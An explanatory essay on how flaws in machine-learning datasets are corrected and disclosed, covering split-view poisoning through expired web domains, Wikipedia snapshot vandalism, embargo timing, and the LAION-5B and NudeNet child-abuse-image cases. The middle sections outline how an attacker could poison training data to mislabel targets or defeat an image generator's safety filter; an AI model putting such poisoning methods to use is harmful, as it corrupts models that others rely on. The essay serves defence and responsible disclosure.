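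Unless the affected items are illegal, the changelog should list each one with its old and new labels, in a format a program can apply to an existing copy. Publishing corrections only for people to read is not enough. The European Union publishes official corrections to its laws, but *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* found that 1,989 of 2,082 testable errors remained in a training dataset of legal texts.

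Maintainers should also warn users directly when a correction could change a decision based on the data. For a test set, they can check this by rescoring well-known models with the corrected labels. If the ranking changes, anyone who used the old ranking to choose a model needs to know. By this standard, the corrections from Northcutt and colleagues needed only a changelog, while those from Volkov and colleagues justify a warning.

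When training labels are corrected, a maintainer could train a small model several times on the old labels and several times on the new ones. A warning is justified if the accuracy for any class differs more between the old and new labels than between runs on the same labels. This is practical for a dataset like ImageNet, since each experiment in the face-blurring study took between one and seven days on at most six GPUs.

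However, the test can give false alarms. When Yang and colleagues blurred the faces, accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, although most of those pictures contained no human face. The models had changed which of the two nearly identical breeds they ranked first. The difference almost vanished when the researchers counted the top five predictions, so a maintainer should check both top-one and top-five accuracy.

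An error in a dataset can also matter without affecting a model's accuracy. The German Credit dataset, which researchers have used since 1994 to predict who will repay a loan, came with a faulty key to eight of its variables. According to Longjohn and colleagues, customers who owned their homes had the code 3, which the key defined as living rent-free. The mistake wouldn't change a model's predictions, because the model uses only the number, but a bank using the key could give a customer the wrong reason for refusing a loan. Ulrike Grömping published a corrected version under a new name in 2019, but the original has remained in wide use, so a direct warning is justified here too.

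One objection to sending a notice about every correction is that people would soon stop reading them. Of 100 randomly chosen errors in EU laws, only 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of the law. If lawyers got an email about every correction, more than half would be about trivial matters. Even serious notices can have little effect. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a study of a group of clinical trials, in which retractions and published warnings made little difference to how often other papers cited the trials.

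But those journals published their notices an average of five years after the trials, and readers had to come across them. A program that downloads a dataset could instead check the changelog and apply minor corrections without anyone having to read a notice. Maintainers would then rarely need to send emails. ImageNet's maintainers, for instance, might have sent three since 2009, about the offensive categories, the blurred faces and the corrected test labels.

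## Ten datasets open to poisoning through expired web domains

A link dataset can be compromised after its maintainer has checked it, because other people run the websites it links to. ImageNet's wrong labels, by contrast, were there from the start, and anyone with a copy could look for them. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues at Google, ETH Zurich, Nvidia and the security company Robust Intelligence examined ten link datasets of pictures. They found that an attacker could have replaced some of the pictures in all ten, but they saw no sign that anybody had, so they could try to get the weakness fixed before it did harm.

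### Why the same list can return different pictures

As with any dataset of links, the pictures at the listed addresses can change after the maintainer collects them. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this "split-view poisoning", because the maintainer and the developer see different versions of the same dataset.

A web address includes a domain name, such as example.org, which its owner rents by the year. If the owner stops paying, anyone can rent the name and decide what every address under it returns. The dataset still lists the old address, so a developer's download program will fetch whatever picture the new owner has put there and store it with the original caption. The new owner can't change the caption, but doesn't have to break into anything or know when people will download the dataset. Criminals already buy lapsed domains for other purposes, such as spreading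 malware through websites that still load code from them.

Older datasets have more lapsed domains, but new ones can have them too. In 2022, 6.48% of the pictures in PubFig, a 2010 list of celebrity photographs, were on expired domains. The researchers checked COYO-700M, a list of 747 million pictures, on the day of its release in August 2022 and found that an attacker could already have taken over 0.1% of it for less than $1,000. Its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some domains had lapsed in that time.

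### How much damage an attacker could have done

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images, for about $60 a year. The same sum would have been enough to control at least 0.01% of each of the other nine datasets. These estimates include only expired domains that a registrar was selling.

To test whether so few pictures could matter, the researchers altered a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match pictures with text. They tried to make the model give a chosen picture the wrong label, such as "apple" for something that wasn't an apple, and to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, treat a harmless picture as sexual. For each target they changed 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, choosing only pictures that an attacker with $1,000 could have replaced. The model gave the wrong label for 60% of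 the targets, and the filter failed for about 90%.

These percentages are rough because the researchers trained one model and tried ten targets for each goal. Still, a tiny share of altered pictures was enough because they all trained the model to make the same mistake, like the red ambulances labelled as fire engines.

This attack affects only people who download the pictures after the attacker takes over the domain. Several of the datasets were years old, so perhaps nobody still downloaded them. To find out, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests that arrived. Their server answered every request with a "not found" error, so they poisoned nobody's data.

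The researchers' six domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from search engines and other automated visitors. The researchers counted an internet address as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those domains, including some from each domain. At least half of its requests to the domains also had to be for that dataset. For CC3M, a list of 3.3 million captioned pictures, these rules reduced the count from 2,401 internet addresses a month to 64. Across the ten datasets, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

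The true number was probably higher, because the rules exclude anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses and most people who used a subset. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of pictures from LAION-2B-en, one of the three parts of LAION-5B. The largest lists had few complete downloads partly because people preferred such subsets.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack, by searching for domains that had changed owners and now returned different pictures. In CC3M, they found one such domain, which belonged to a domain trader and returned an advertisement for every request. In LAION-400M, they found that 175 million pictures had changed within months of the dataset's release, but none of the domains they examined looked malicious. This is reassuring, though the search covered only two of the ten datasets.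 The researchers had not kept the original LAION-400M pictures, so they had to compare numerical summaries of what the pictures showed, and a careful attacker might have been able to change a picture while keeping its summary almost the same.

### Whom the researchers told

Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets and suggested an integrity check: they should publish a cryptographic hash of each original picture, so that the download program can discard any picture that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted this:

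| Dataset | Released | Pictures on expired domains | Complete downloads a month (minimum) | Cryptographic hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 7 | Added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | 4 | Added after the warning |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | 2 | Added after the warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 10 | Added after the warning |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 33 | Added after the warning |
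| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 29 | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 5 | None |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 3 | None |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 7 | Already present |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 15 | Already present |

The hashes in FaceScrub and PubFig had done little good, because nearly all the programs people used to download these datasets didn't check them. So the researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, which accounted for 77% of the traffic to their domains. This was a sensible choice of whom to approach, since one change to the program could protect users of many datasets.

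COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same after harmless changes to a picture, such as resizing or slight edits. But an attacker can design a different picture that produces the same hash.

The researchers also told Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, about a related weakness. Wikipedia publishes copies of all its articles on a predictable schedule, and many developers train language models on them. Someone who vandalises an article just before it is copied could get the false text into the published copy, even if volunteers correct the live article minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could do this to 6.5% of English articles. They suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day to include volunteers' corrections. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

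Reviewers of the paper at a security conference objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that this protection was missing from every large dataset of the past decade. The reviewers were right that the defence was old, but maintainers have little reason to defend against a weakness they have never heard of.

### Why many developers leave the check off

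Maintainers and developers also have a practical reason to avoid hashes, because a hash stops matching even if a website only recompresses the picture. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who used only matching pictures would have lost two-thirds of the dataset, mostly because of harmless changes. LAION-400M's maintainers therefore made the hashes optional. The researchers wrote that many people "prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

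A simpler measure would be to delete every entry on an expired domain. In 2022 this would have removed less than 7% of each of the ten datasets. But more domains expire every month, so the maintainer would have to keep checking for them, and developers would have to fetch the latest list before each download. The checks would also miss expired domains that someone had already bought.

Hash verification is still optional. In October 2026 the program's download page, PyPI's *img2dataset*, listed it as off by default and recommended it to people who "want to be extra safe". Some copies of the datasets have no hashes to check, including Google's copy of Conceptual 12M on Hugging Face. The dataset's description, Hugging Face's *Conceptual 12M*, lists only an address and a caption for each picture. Its file list, Hugging Face's *conceptual_12m*, included no hash file in May 2026 and had not changed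 for over two years. Anyone who gets the dataset there can check the pictures only if they know that hashes exist elsewhere.

Only some newer datasets include hashes. Carlini and colleagues reported that MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, all released after the first version of their paper, still lacked them. But CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion pictures released in April 2023, included them. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced CommonPool, describes the hash as a "Safeguard for data poisoning".

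A private message to ten maintainers could not reach people who were about to build new datasets. The published paper could, but some dataset builders evidently missed it or decided that hashes weren't worth the trouble. In February 2026 the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, from a US government research programme, still urged organisations to check the integrity of data they download from the internet.

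Hashes also can't catch content that was already bad when the maintainer collected it, because they show only that a picture is the one the maintainer collected. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies one way this could happen to text, in which attackers post comments on other people's websites. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned.

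### The people who already had the pictures

The maintainers could not pass the warning on to people who had already downloaded the datasets because they did not know who those people were. When a dataset is a list of links, even the host of the list may not know who collected the pictures, because the requests go to thousands of websites and each website's owner sees only the requests to that site.

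For a few months, Carlini and colleagues had a record of downloads as they happened, which no maintainer had. They stored a hash of each internet address instead of the address and promised to delete the records after the study. This protected people's privacy but left no contact list. The researchers posted an explanation of the study on their domains' home pages, assuring visitors that they did not need to do anything. That was true of those domains, since the researchers had sent no pictures, but the assurance didn't cover the other expired domains in the same dataset.

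New hashes protect people who already downloaded the dataset only if they hear about the hashes and can compare them with their old copies. By default, img2dataset shrinks each picture to 256 pixels square, so the stored file would fail the comparison even if the original was genuine, but the current version also records a cryptographic hash (SHA-256) of the original picture. Developers can compare these hashes with the new ones without downloading anything again, but not if they kept only the resized pictures.

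The researchers' search for past attacks suggests a more useful notice for these people. A maintainer could publish a list of domains that had changed owners, with the date of each change. Anyone who had downloaded a picture from one of those domains after that date could inspect or delete it and keep the rest. In CC3M, the researchers found only one real candidate for a past attack among the domains with more than ten pictures. Readers of such a notice would have had very little to do, compared with readers of a warning that any of 3.3 million pictures might be suspect.

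### Embargoes in software

Coordinated disclosure is standard practice in software security. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the company or group that makes the program. The researcher keeps the details private for an agreed time, called an embargo, and then publishes them. The embargo gives the vendor time to write a patch, which replaces the faulty part, before most attackers know what to look for. The deadline discourages the vendor from ignoring the report.

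Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. By July 2019, vendors had met this deadline for 95.5% of the flaws the team reported (Project Zero, 2019). From 2021 the team also gave users time to install the patch. Under this *90+30 policy*, if a vendor released a patch on day 47, the team published the details 30 days later, on day 77.

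Correcting a published dataset doesn't repair existing copies the way an update replaces faulty code on a phone. When LAION added hashes to its lists, the pictures people had already downloaded stayed the same, and so did every model trained on them. An embargo on a dataset can therefore end with the official version fixed and most of the affected people no better off.

Software has a milder form of this problem. A chip maker may fix a driver quickly, while the phone companies that use it take months to pass the fix on. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the details would come out. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, hoped this would prompt companies that use the product to ask for the fix. He called each announcement "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because it included no technical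 details.

This looks like a good model for datasets, since the people who need a warning are also further down the chain. But attackers may now be able to learn a lot from even a vague alert. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch was available, with only a rough idea of what it concerned. An alert about a "problem with the links in LAION-400M" would have been an even clearer hint, because lapsed domains are one of the first things an expert would check.

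AI has also made long embargoes harder to defend. On 13 November 2026, Project Zero announced that it would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch had come out late in that period. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The reasons, according to Silvanovich (2026) in *Policy and Disclosure*, are that attackers with AI are more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo and can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. She explains that the team is shortening the deadline gradually because vendors need time to speed up their work, and some might stop trying to meet the deadline if it moved to 30 days at once.

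Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a faster change. For flaws the AI company reports from January 2027, the embargo will fall from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic says different models increasingly find the same bugs. It will also contact an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, which could be useful for datasets whose maintainers have moved on. The full policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress.

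### How long to keep a dataset's weakness private

Carlini and colleagues' figures make it possible to estimate what an embargo costs. More than 800 downloads in six months is about 4.4 a day across the ten datasets. A 90-day embargo would therefore cover roughly 400 downloads, a 30-day embargo about 130 and a seven-day embargo about 30. (The monthly minimums in the table give a slightly lower rate, or about 345 downloads in 90 days.)

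People who download during the embargo don't know about the weakness. An immediate warning would tell them, but if the maintainers have no hashes ready, it would also alert attackers while many downloads are still unprotected. Whether to warn immediately depends on which would do more harm, leaving downloaders uninformed or alerting attackers early.

Suppose *n* downloads happen before the hashes are ready. If the weakness stays secret, each download has a probability *q* of including an attacker's pictures, because somebody else may have discovered it. If the researchers announce the weakness immediately, more attackers will try it, and the probability rises to *p* for people who miss or ignore the warning. Let *u* be the share of downloads made by those people. The expected number of poisoned downloads is *n* × *q* with an embargo and *n* × *u* × *p* without one. The embargo is better if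 *q* is less than *u* × *p*.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, but invented figures show how the comparison works. With 400 downloads, *q* at 1%, *p* at 10% and *u* at 50%, the embargo leads to four poisoned downloads and immediate publicity leads to 20, so waiting is better. If attackers are likely to find the weakness themselves and *q* is 8%, the embargo leads to 32, so publishing is better. Publishing is also better if *q* is 1% but the warning reaches nearly everyone, because with *u* at 5%, immediate publicity leads to only two poisoned downloads.

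So the better a maintainer can reach the people who download a dataset, the shorter the embargo should be. For these ten datasets, *u* would have been high, because nobody could contact the downloaders and many people miss even a public notice. In 2022 *q* was probably low, because the researchers found no attacks. A short embargo was therefore reasonable. An embargo of the same length is harder to justify now, because AI increases both *q* and *p*, and *q* has more room to rise since it started much lower.

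The comparison leaves out some harms. Even if no attack happens, 400 more people will have copies they may later have to check, and some will have trained models on them. Downloads also differ in importance, since one might be used for a student's coursework and another for a model with millions of users. If a maintainer knows that a large company is about to start an expensive training run, it makes sense to warn that company privately during the embargo.

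There is little reason for secrecy once the hashes are ready. Developers have to turn on the check themselves, so unannounced hashes protect almost no one, and an attacker who notices them may guess why they are there. If the maintainers had finished in two weeks, about 60 downloads would have happened under the embargo. Waiting out the 90 days would have left another 340 people without a warning they could have acted on. The embargo should end as soon as downloaders can do something useful, with 90 days as the limit for a slow maintainer.

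There is no reason to wait if somebody is already sending out altered pictures. Anthropic allows seven days for software flaws that attackers are exploiting, because the vendor needs time to write a patch. A dataset maintainer can act faster by deleting the attacker's domains from the list, and developers can delete the same entries from their own copies. They need only the domain names and dates to do this, so the notice doesn't have to reveal the trigger if the pictures contain a backdoor.

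## LAION-5B: illegal images found in a dataset behind popular image generators

In March 2023 LAION, a German non-profit organisation, computed hashes for the pictures in LAION-5B to protect the dataset from the expired-domain attack. Nine months later, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the dataset's 5.85 billion links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The hashes then helped LAION find illegal links without opening them. Warning people was harder, because developers with copies of the dataset needed to know which entries to delete, but a list of those entries would also have shown other people where to find the images.

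The fault affected many people because LAION-5B was widely used. Stability AI, a London company, funded its development, and parts of it were used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION's paper on the dataset also won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* (Gupta, 2024) reports that reviewers had raised severe ethical concerns about harmful and copyrighted content. The conference's ethics reviewers still recommended accepting the paper, reasoning that LAION would otherwise share the dataset elsewhere.

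### Reports before the Stanford study

LAION knew of the risk from the beginning. In 2021 a researcher asked on its public chat server how it dealt with illegal material. Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, replied that the team had tried to remove links to it, but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In 2022 Google decided not to release an image generator trained partly on LAION-400M, after an audit had found pornography and racist slurs in the data (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children*).

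A more specific report came in August 2022, when a user told Hugging Face, which hosted LAION-5B, about an entry whose description seemed to refer to paedophilia. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that an engineer who had worked on the dataset replied in March 2023 that the link was dead, but that they had removed it anyway because the caption was inappropriate. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who noticed the exchange, called the seven-month wait "highly questionable". Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had also been flagging at least some of the images in online forums since April 2023.

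After Champandard raised the matter publicly, Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, replied that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM "and none has been found". That may well have been true, because few people could look. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, the Stanford Internet Observatory's chief technologist, explained that people had noticed suspicious captions but could not legally search for the images, so the evidence remained anecdotal.

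Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that police and authorised reporting hotlines can legally hold CSAM. AI developers generally can't, although they can get hashes of known images from the hotlines. The general public can't have either the images or the hashes. If a user reports a caption only to the dataset's host, the host may not be legally able to look at the image either, so one of them also needs to send the report to a hotline.

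### How the researchers checked pictures without viewing them

Thiel's team began work in about September 2023, after an outside party reported suspicious content in the dataset and said they had been unable to get anyone to act on it. The outside party was probably Champandard, since 404 Media names him as the source of a tip that led Thiel to pursue the subject. The sample that prompted the study contained no matches for known CSAM, but the team decided to search more systematically.

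In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) combined several methods to look for CSAM in LAION-5B. The main one used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. The researchers sent PhotoDNA only web addresses and it fetched the pictures, so none passed through Stanford's computers. At its default limit of about five addresses a second, checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years, so the team started with a small part that seemed most likely to contain CSAM.

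The researchers sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could view the pictures and reject any false matches. The researchers then used the confirmed matches to find entries with similar content, and ran those through PhotoDNA too. They used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for uncatalogued abuse images, and sent the most likely results to the Canadian centre. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of CSAM in the United States, gave them access to cryptographic hashes of known images, which they compared with hashes already stored in the dataset.

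The team examined more than 32 million entries, or about 0.5% of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). They found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. Thiel told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what the team had found.

The team undercounted the illegal images partly because about 30% of the addresses it checked were dead. Someone who downloaded the dataset's images in 2022 could still have the ones from those addresses, so even a full list of the illegal links that still worked in late 2023 would not have covered everything in older copies.

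### Who heard first

Both child-protection centres heard during the study, and work began on removing the original pictures from the web. LAION heard much later, after at least two news organisations:

| Who | When they heard | How |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford researchers | About September 2023 | An outside party approached them |
| Canadian and US child-protection centres | During the study | From the researchers |
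| Bloomberg and 404 Media | By 19 December | 404 Media saw the study before publication |
| LAION | 19 December | From Bloomberg |
| People with copies of the dataset | From 19 December | From LAION's website or the news |

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December, and Stanford published the report the next day. When LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024, it complained about how it had learned of the problem. LAION (2024) wrote that Stanford had known for "many weeks or even months", and that researchers should tell the affected organisation before the press so that it has time to act.

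Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not communicated with LAION before the study came out. He added that the team did not intend it as "some kind of gotcha". However, Gizmodo's *An Influential AI Dataset Contains Thousands of Suspected Child Sexual Abuse Images* reported that LAION acted after receiving an embargoed copy of the report. Both accounts could be true if a journalist sent LAION the copy.

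LAION was right that an earlier private warning could have helped. It withdrew the dataset on the day it heard, without knowing which links were illegal, and it could have done the same weeks earlier. The expired-domain study had recorded at least 13 complete downloads a month of LAION-5B's three parts. If that rate still held in late 2023, each month of delay allowed at least 13 more downloads that could contain illegal images. A private warning also wouldn't have told anyone outside LAION where to find the images.

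The main argument for Stanford's approach is that earlier reports had achieved little. If LAION had responded to a private warning by deleting individual entries, as its engineer did in March 2023, the deletions could have drawn attention to the illegal links and changed the dataset before the researchers finished checking it. But the researchers could have reduced these risks by asking LAION to withdraw the whole dataset and giving it a short deadline.

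Telling the child-protection centres first made sense because they could confirm the matches and help get the original pictures taken down. Once the centres had confirmed even a few matches, the researchers should have told LAION and Hugging Face, and could then have published as soon as the dataset was offline. A long embargo would have achieved little, because LAION needed only a day to withdraw its dataset, whereas the maintainers in the expired-domain study needed time to prepare hashes.

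LAION gave less help to people who already had copies. In its August 2024 account, LAION says it posted an update urging users to delete the dataset or remove suspected links. But the notice LAION (2023) published on 19 December contains no such request. In it, LAION announces a temporary withdrawal "in an abundance of caution" and invites the Stanford researchers to help improve the filters. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION added that European law required the abuse data to be deleted immediately, but it did not explain how someone with a copy could find that data.

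Stanford asked anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or "work with intermediaries to clean the material", O'Brien and Hadero reported. Gupta recommended that organisations also search their servers for models trained on the dataset. Deleting everything was probably the only practical choice for a small laboratory, since it had no safe way to pick out the illegal pictures.

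### Why a list of deleted links would be dangerous

Unlike ImageNet's maintainers, who could publish the identification numbers of every category they rejected, LAION could not publish the illegal links. Thiel told Hendrix that he had first hoped to find the illegal entries and have them removed. He then realised that the datasets were in repositories that record every change, so removing a few thousand links would create a public list of exactly those links.

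Even without a changelog, anyone with both the old dataset of, say, 1,000 entries and a corrected one of 998 could compare them and find the two missing links. Any new version would so have to leave out much more than the known illegal links. By December 2023 Thiel thought the datasets "kind of just need to be scratched", with perhaps a few copies kept for research.

LAION took up this idea in Re-LAION-5B, which it released on 30 August 2024. The new version contains about 5.5 billion of the original entries and no new ones. LAION removed about 65 million entries in all, including every link that matched a list of known or suspected CSAM. Most of the removed entries were other pictures that its software rated as very likely to be sexual and whose captions contained suspicious words.

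A developer with an old copy can download the new list and delete every entry that isn't in it. The developer can't tell from this which deleted entries were illegal, because LAION removed about 29,000 entries for every matched link. LAION says the same comparison works for derivatives. Someone who has downloaded the pictures also has to delete the files for those entries, but doesn't have to download the rest again.

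This is a good solution to the changelog problem, although the ratio overstates how well it hides the illegal links. Some removed entries are more likely to be illegal than others, and an old copy contains other information that could narrow the search. However, anyone with an old copy had that information before LAION published the new version. The extra deletions also take little of value from the dataset, since they amount to 1.1% of it and many developers would not have wanted those pictures anyway.

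Future corrections will need the same protection. If LAION removed only 100 newly found links from Re-LAION-5B, anyone could identify all 100 by comparing the two releases. Hiding them at the same ratio would mean removing about 2.9 million entries. A maintainer should therefore group corrections into occasional releases instead of publishing each one as it arrives. But this leaves illegal links in circulation for longer, so the maintainer should suspend downloads if the child-protection centres find links that still work.

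### How LAION found the links

LAION could not inspect the suspicious pictures, and downloading the dataset again would have meant collecting the illegal images. But it still had the image hashes from March 2023. Between February and April 2024, child-protection organisations and Thiel sent it hashes of known or suspected CSAM. LAION compared the two sets and removed the matching links without opening them. This also worked for links that had died since March 2023.

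| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, without repeats | | 2,236 |

The separate counts add up to 2,861, which includes some entries more than once because they matched more than one list. The Canadian charity and its British counterpart, the Internet Watch Foundation, can legally hold the original images, so they can compute these hashes themselves. LAION had hashes to compare with theirs only because it had prepared for data poisoning.

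The 2,236 matches include the 1,008 links that outside organisations had validated for Stanford. Some of the other 1,228 may be working links that the Stanford team never checked, because it examined about 0.5% of the entries, while LAION compared hashes for the whole dataset. LAION argues that the 1,228 are very likely dead because Stanford had used the same Canadian information and counted only working links, but that would follow only if Stanford had checked them all.

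LAION also calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to CSAM known to its partners, but its method finds only exact copies. At least 1,400 of Thiel's 3,114 hashes matched nothing in LAION's records, perhaps because websites had altered the files after March 2023. The larger deletion hides which links were illegal and may also have removed some that the hashes missed, though nobody knows how many.

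During the review, Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch contacted LAION directly to report 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of them, but as a precaution it removed every link that matched the report. LAION could inspect the pictures because they were legal. It could also hide their removal among the 65 million other deletions.

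LAION released Re-LAION-5B more than eight months after withdrawing the original dataset. Until then, anyone who wanted to keep an old copy had to clean it without LAION's comparison list. After the release, LAION urged laboratories still using the old version to switch. It also required people to give their affiliation before downloading the new version from Hugging Face, but those who most needed the comparison list had downloaded the old dataset without giving theirs.

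### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Models trained on the old dataset were still in circulation. Thiel was most worried about Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the New York company Runway released in 2022. Stability AI had paid for the computing power to train it. The Stanford report called it "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery" and recommended that, where feasible, platforms stop distributing versions without safeguards.

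The illegal images were only part of the reason. Thiel explained to Hendrix that the early models had also learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult sexual images, and could combine the two. In a harmless example of this, Kale and colleagues trained image generators on pictures of people with blonde hair and separate pictures of people wearing glasses. The models could then generate blonde people in glasses, although no training picture had shown both.

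Removing pictures of children does not reliably prevent this either. CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* describes a 2026 study led by Ana-Maria Cretu that tested this defence. According to Kale and colleagues, her team used glasses as a harmless substitute for nudity and found that a model could still generate children wearing glasses after 94% of the pictures of children were removed. Retraining a model without the 2,236 matched links may therefore not stop it from producing abuse images.

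This also affects which version of Re-LAION-5B a developer should choose. Both versions exclude the known illegal links, but the main one still contains a lot of adult material. The other, called research-safe, leaves out 176 million entries to remove most of that material. A warning with only the instruction to "switch to the new dataset" would omit this important difference.

Few hosts acted on Stanford's recommendation at first. On 29 December 2023 Thiel said he did not know of any platform that had removed a model because of the report. Stability AI said it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion, and noted that Runway had released version 1.5. Many people also had the model on their own computers, and Lloyd Richardson, the Canadian centre's director of information technology, said that could not be taken back.

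In April 2024 ten companies, including Stability AI and the model-sharing site Civitai, promised to follow child-safety principles that included limiting the distribution of models that produce abuse material. Yet people downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face more than six million times in a single month that summer, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Asked for the article why the model was still available, Hugging Face did not answer directly but said it encouraged people to use a safer version.

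Runway removed the model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company about the model days earlier. Runway, however, described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

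Like Microsoft's explanation for withdrawing MS-Celeb-1M, this gave users no reason to stop using their copies. Some users learned of the removal from other users. On another model's discussion page, muhammad-mujtaba-ai posted *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, telling people that Runway's version was gone and that they should use something else. The post did not mention the training data, so a reader could easily have mistaken the removal for a broken link and looked for another copy.

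In August 2024, eight months after the Stanford report received widespread press coverage, Civitai still offered copies of the model and hundreds of others derived from it. A spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that the site did not know what data the model had been trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. If Civitai had missed the news, a direct notice could have told it which dataset was involved, but it would still have had to accept training on CSAM as a reason to remove a model.

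The model also remained available on Hugging Face in 2026, as a copy that another user uploaded. A warning at the top of the copy's page, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, describes Runway's original as "now deprecated" and says that the uploader has no connection with Runway. Users of this copy are more likely to see that warning than a message on Runway's website, but it does not explain why the original came down, which is what they most need to know.

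Other models now present similar risks. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a European watchdog found seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when plainly asked, and that only 3% had any moderation. In *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, Thorn names Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an example of a model with CSAM in its training data and asks the builders and hosts of such models to remove them.

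Thorn's Rebecca Portnoff suggested in 2023 that child-protection groups could assign hashes to misused models, as they already do for abuse images. A host could then find exact copies under any name and remove them or attach a warning. The method would not find fine-tuned versions. Thiel estimated that thousands of models were already based on version 1.5, so a host would also need records of which model each one came from.

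### NudeNet

When the Canadian centre reported its findings in 2025, NudeNet, the dataset for training nudity detectors, had been available on Academic Torrents since June 2019. More than 120 of the nearly 680 images the centre identified showed known victims, including Canadian and American survivors.

The centre gave notice in an order closer to what LAION had wanted. It first sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents, and the identified images were no longer available there by the time it told the public. It could also inspect the images itself, so it did not need an outside organisation to confirm them. Its count is probably too low, because it looked only for images it already knew about.

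Because NudeNet contains picture files, anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had the illegal pictures on disk. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it or relied on a classifier trained on it. At least one research group that used the dataset was in Canada. The public announcement does not mention anyone contacting these researchers directly, although the centre could have found contact details for many of them in their papers.

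The centre advised people who distribute or use training datasets to work with organisations that can verify suspicious images. It also asked university ethics boards to examine the source of the data before approving AI research. This advice could help people who still have NudeNet's pictures. But most of the academic projects the centre reviewed had used only the classifier or model, and its recommendations do not cover whether those projects should stop using it.

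## Hugging Face and Common Crawl: what a host can tell its users

Hugging Face distributed both LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it was better placed than LAION or Runway to warn the people who had downloaded them. But a host can write to past downloaders only if it knows who they are, and anyone can download an ungated dataset from Hugging Face without logging in.

### What Hugging Face records

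The download count on a dataset's page is a poor guide to how many people have the data. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* explains that all the files one IP address fetches within five minutes count as a single download. Two colleagues who share an address may count as one, while a program that fetches the dataset every hour counts 24 times a day. This method requires no information about the user. Before September 2024, the count left out anyone who downloaded the files by hand.

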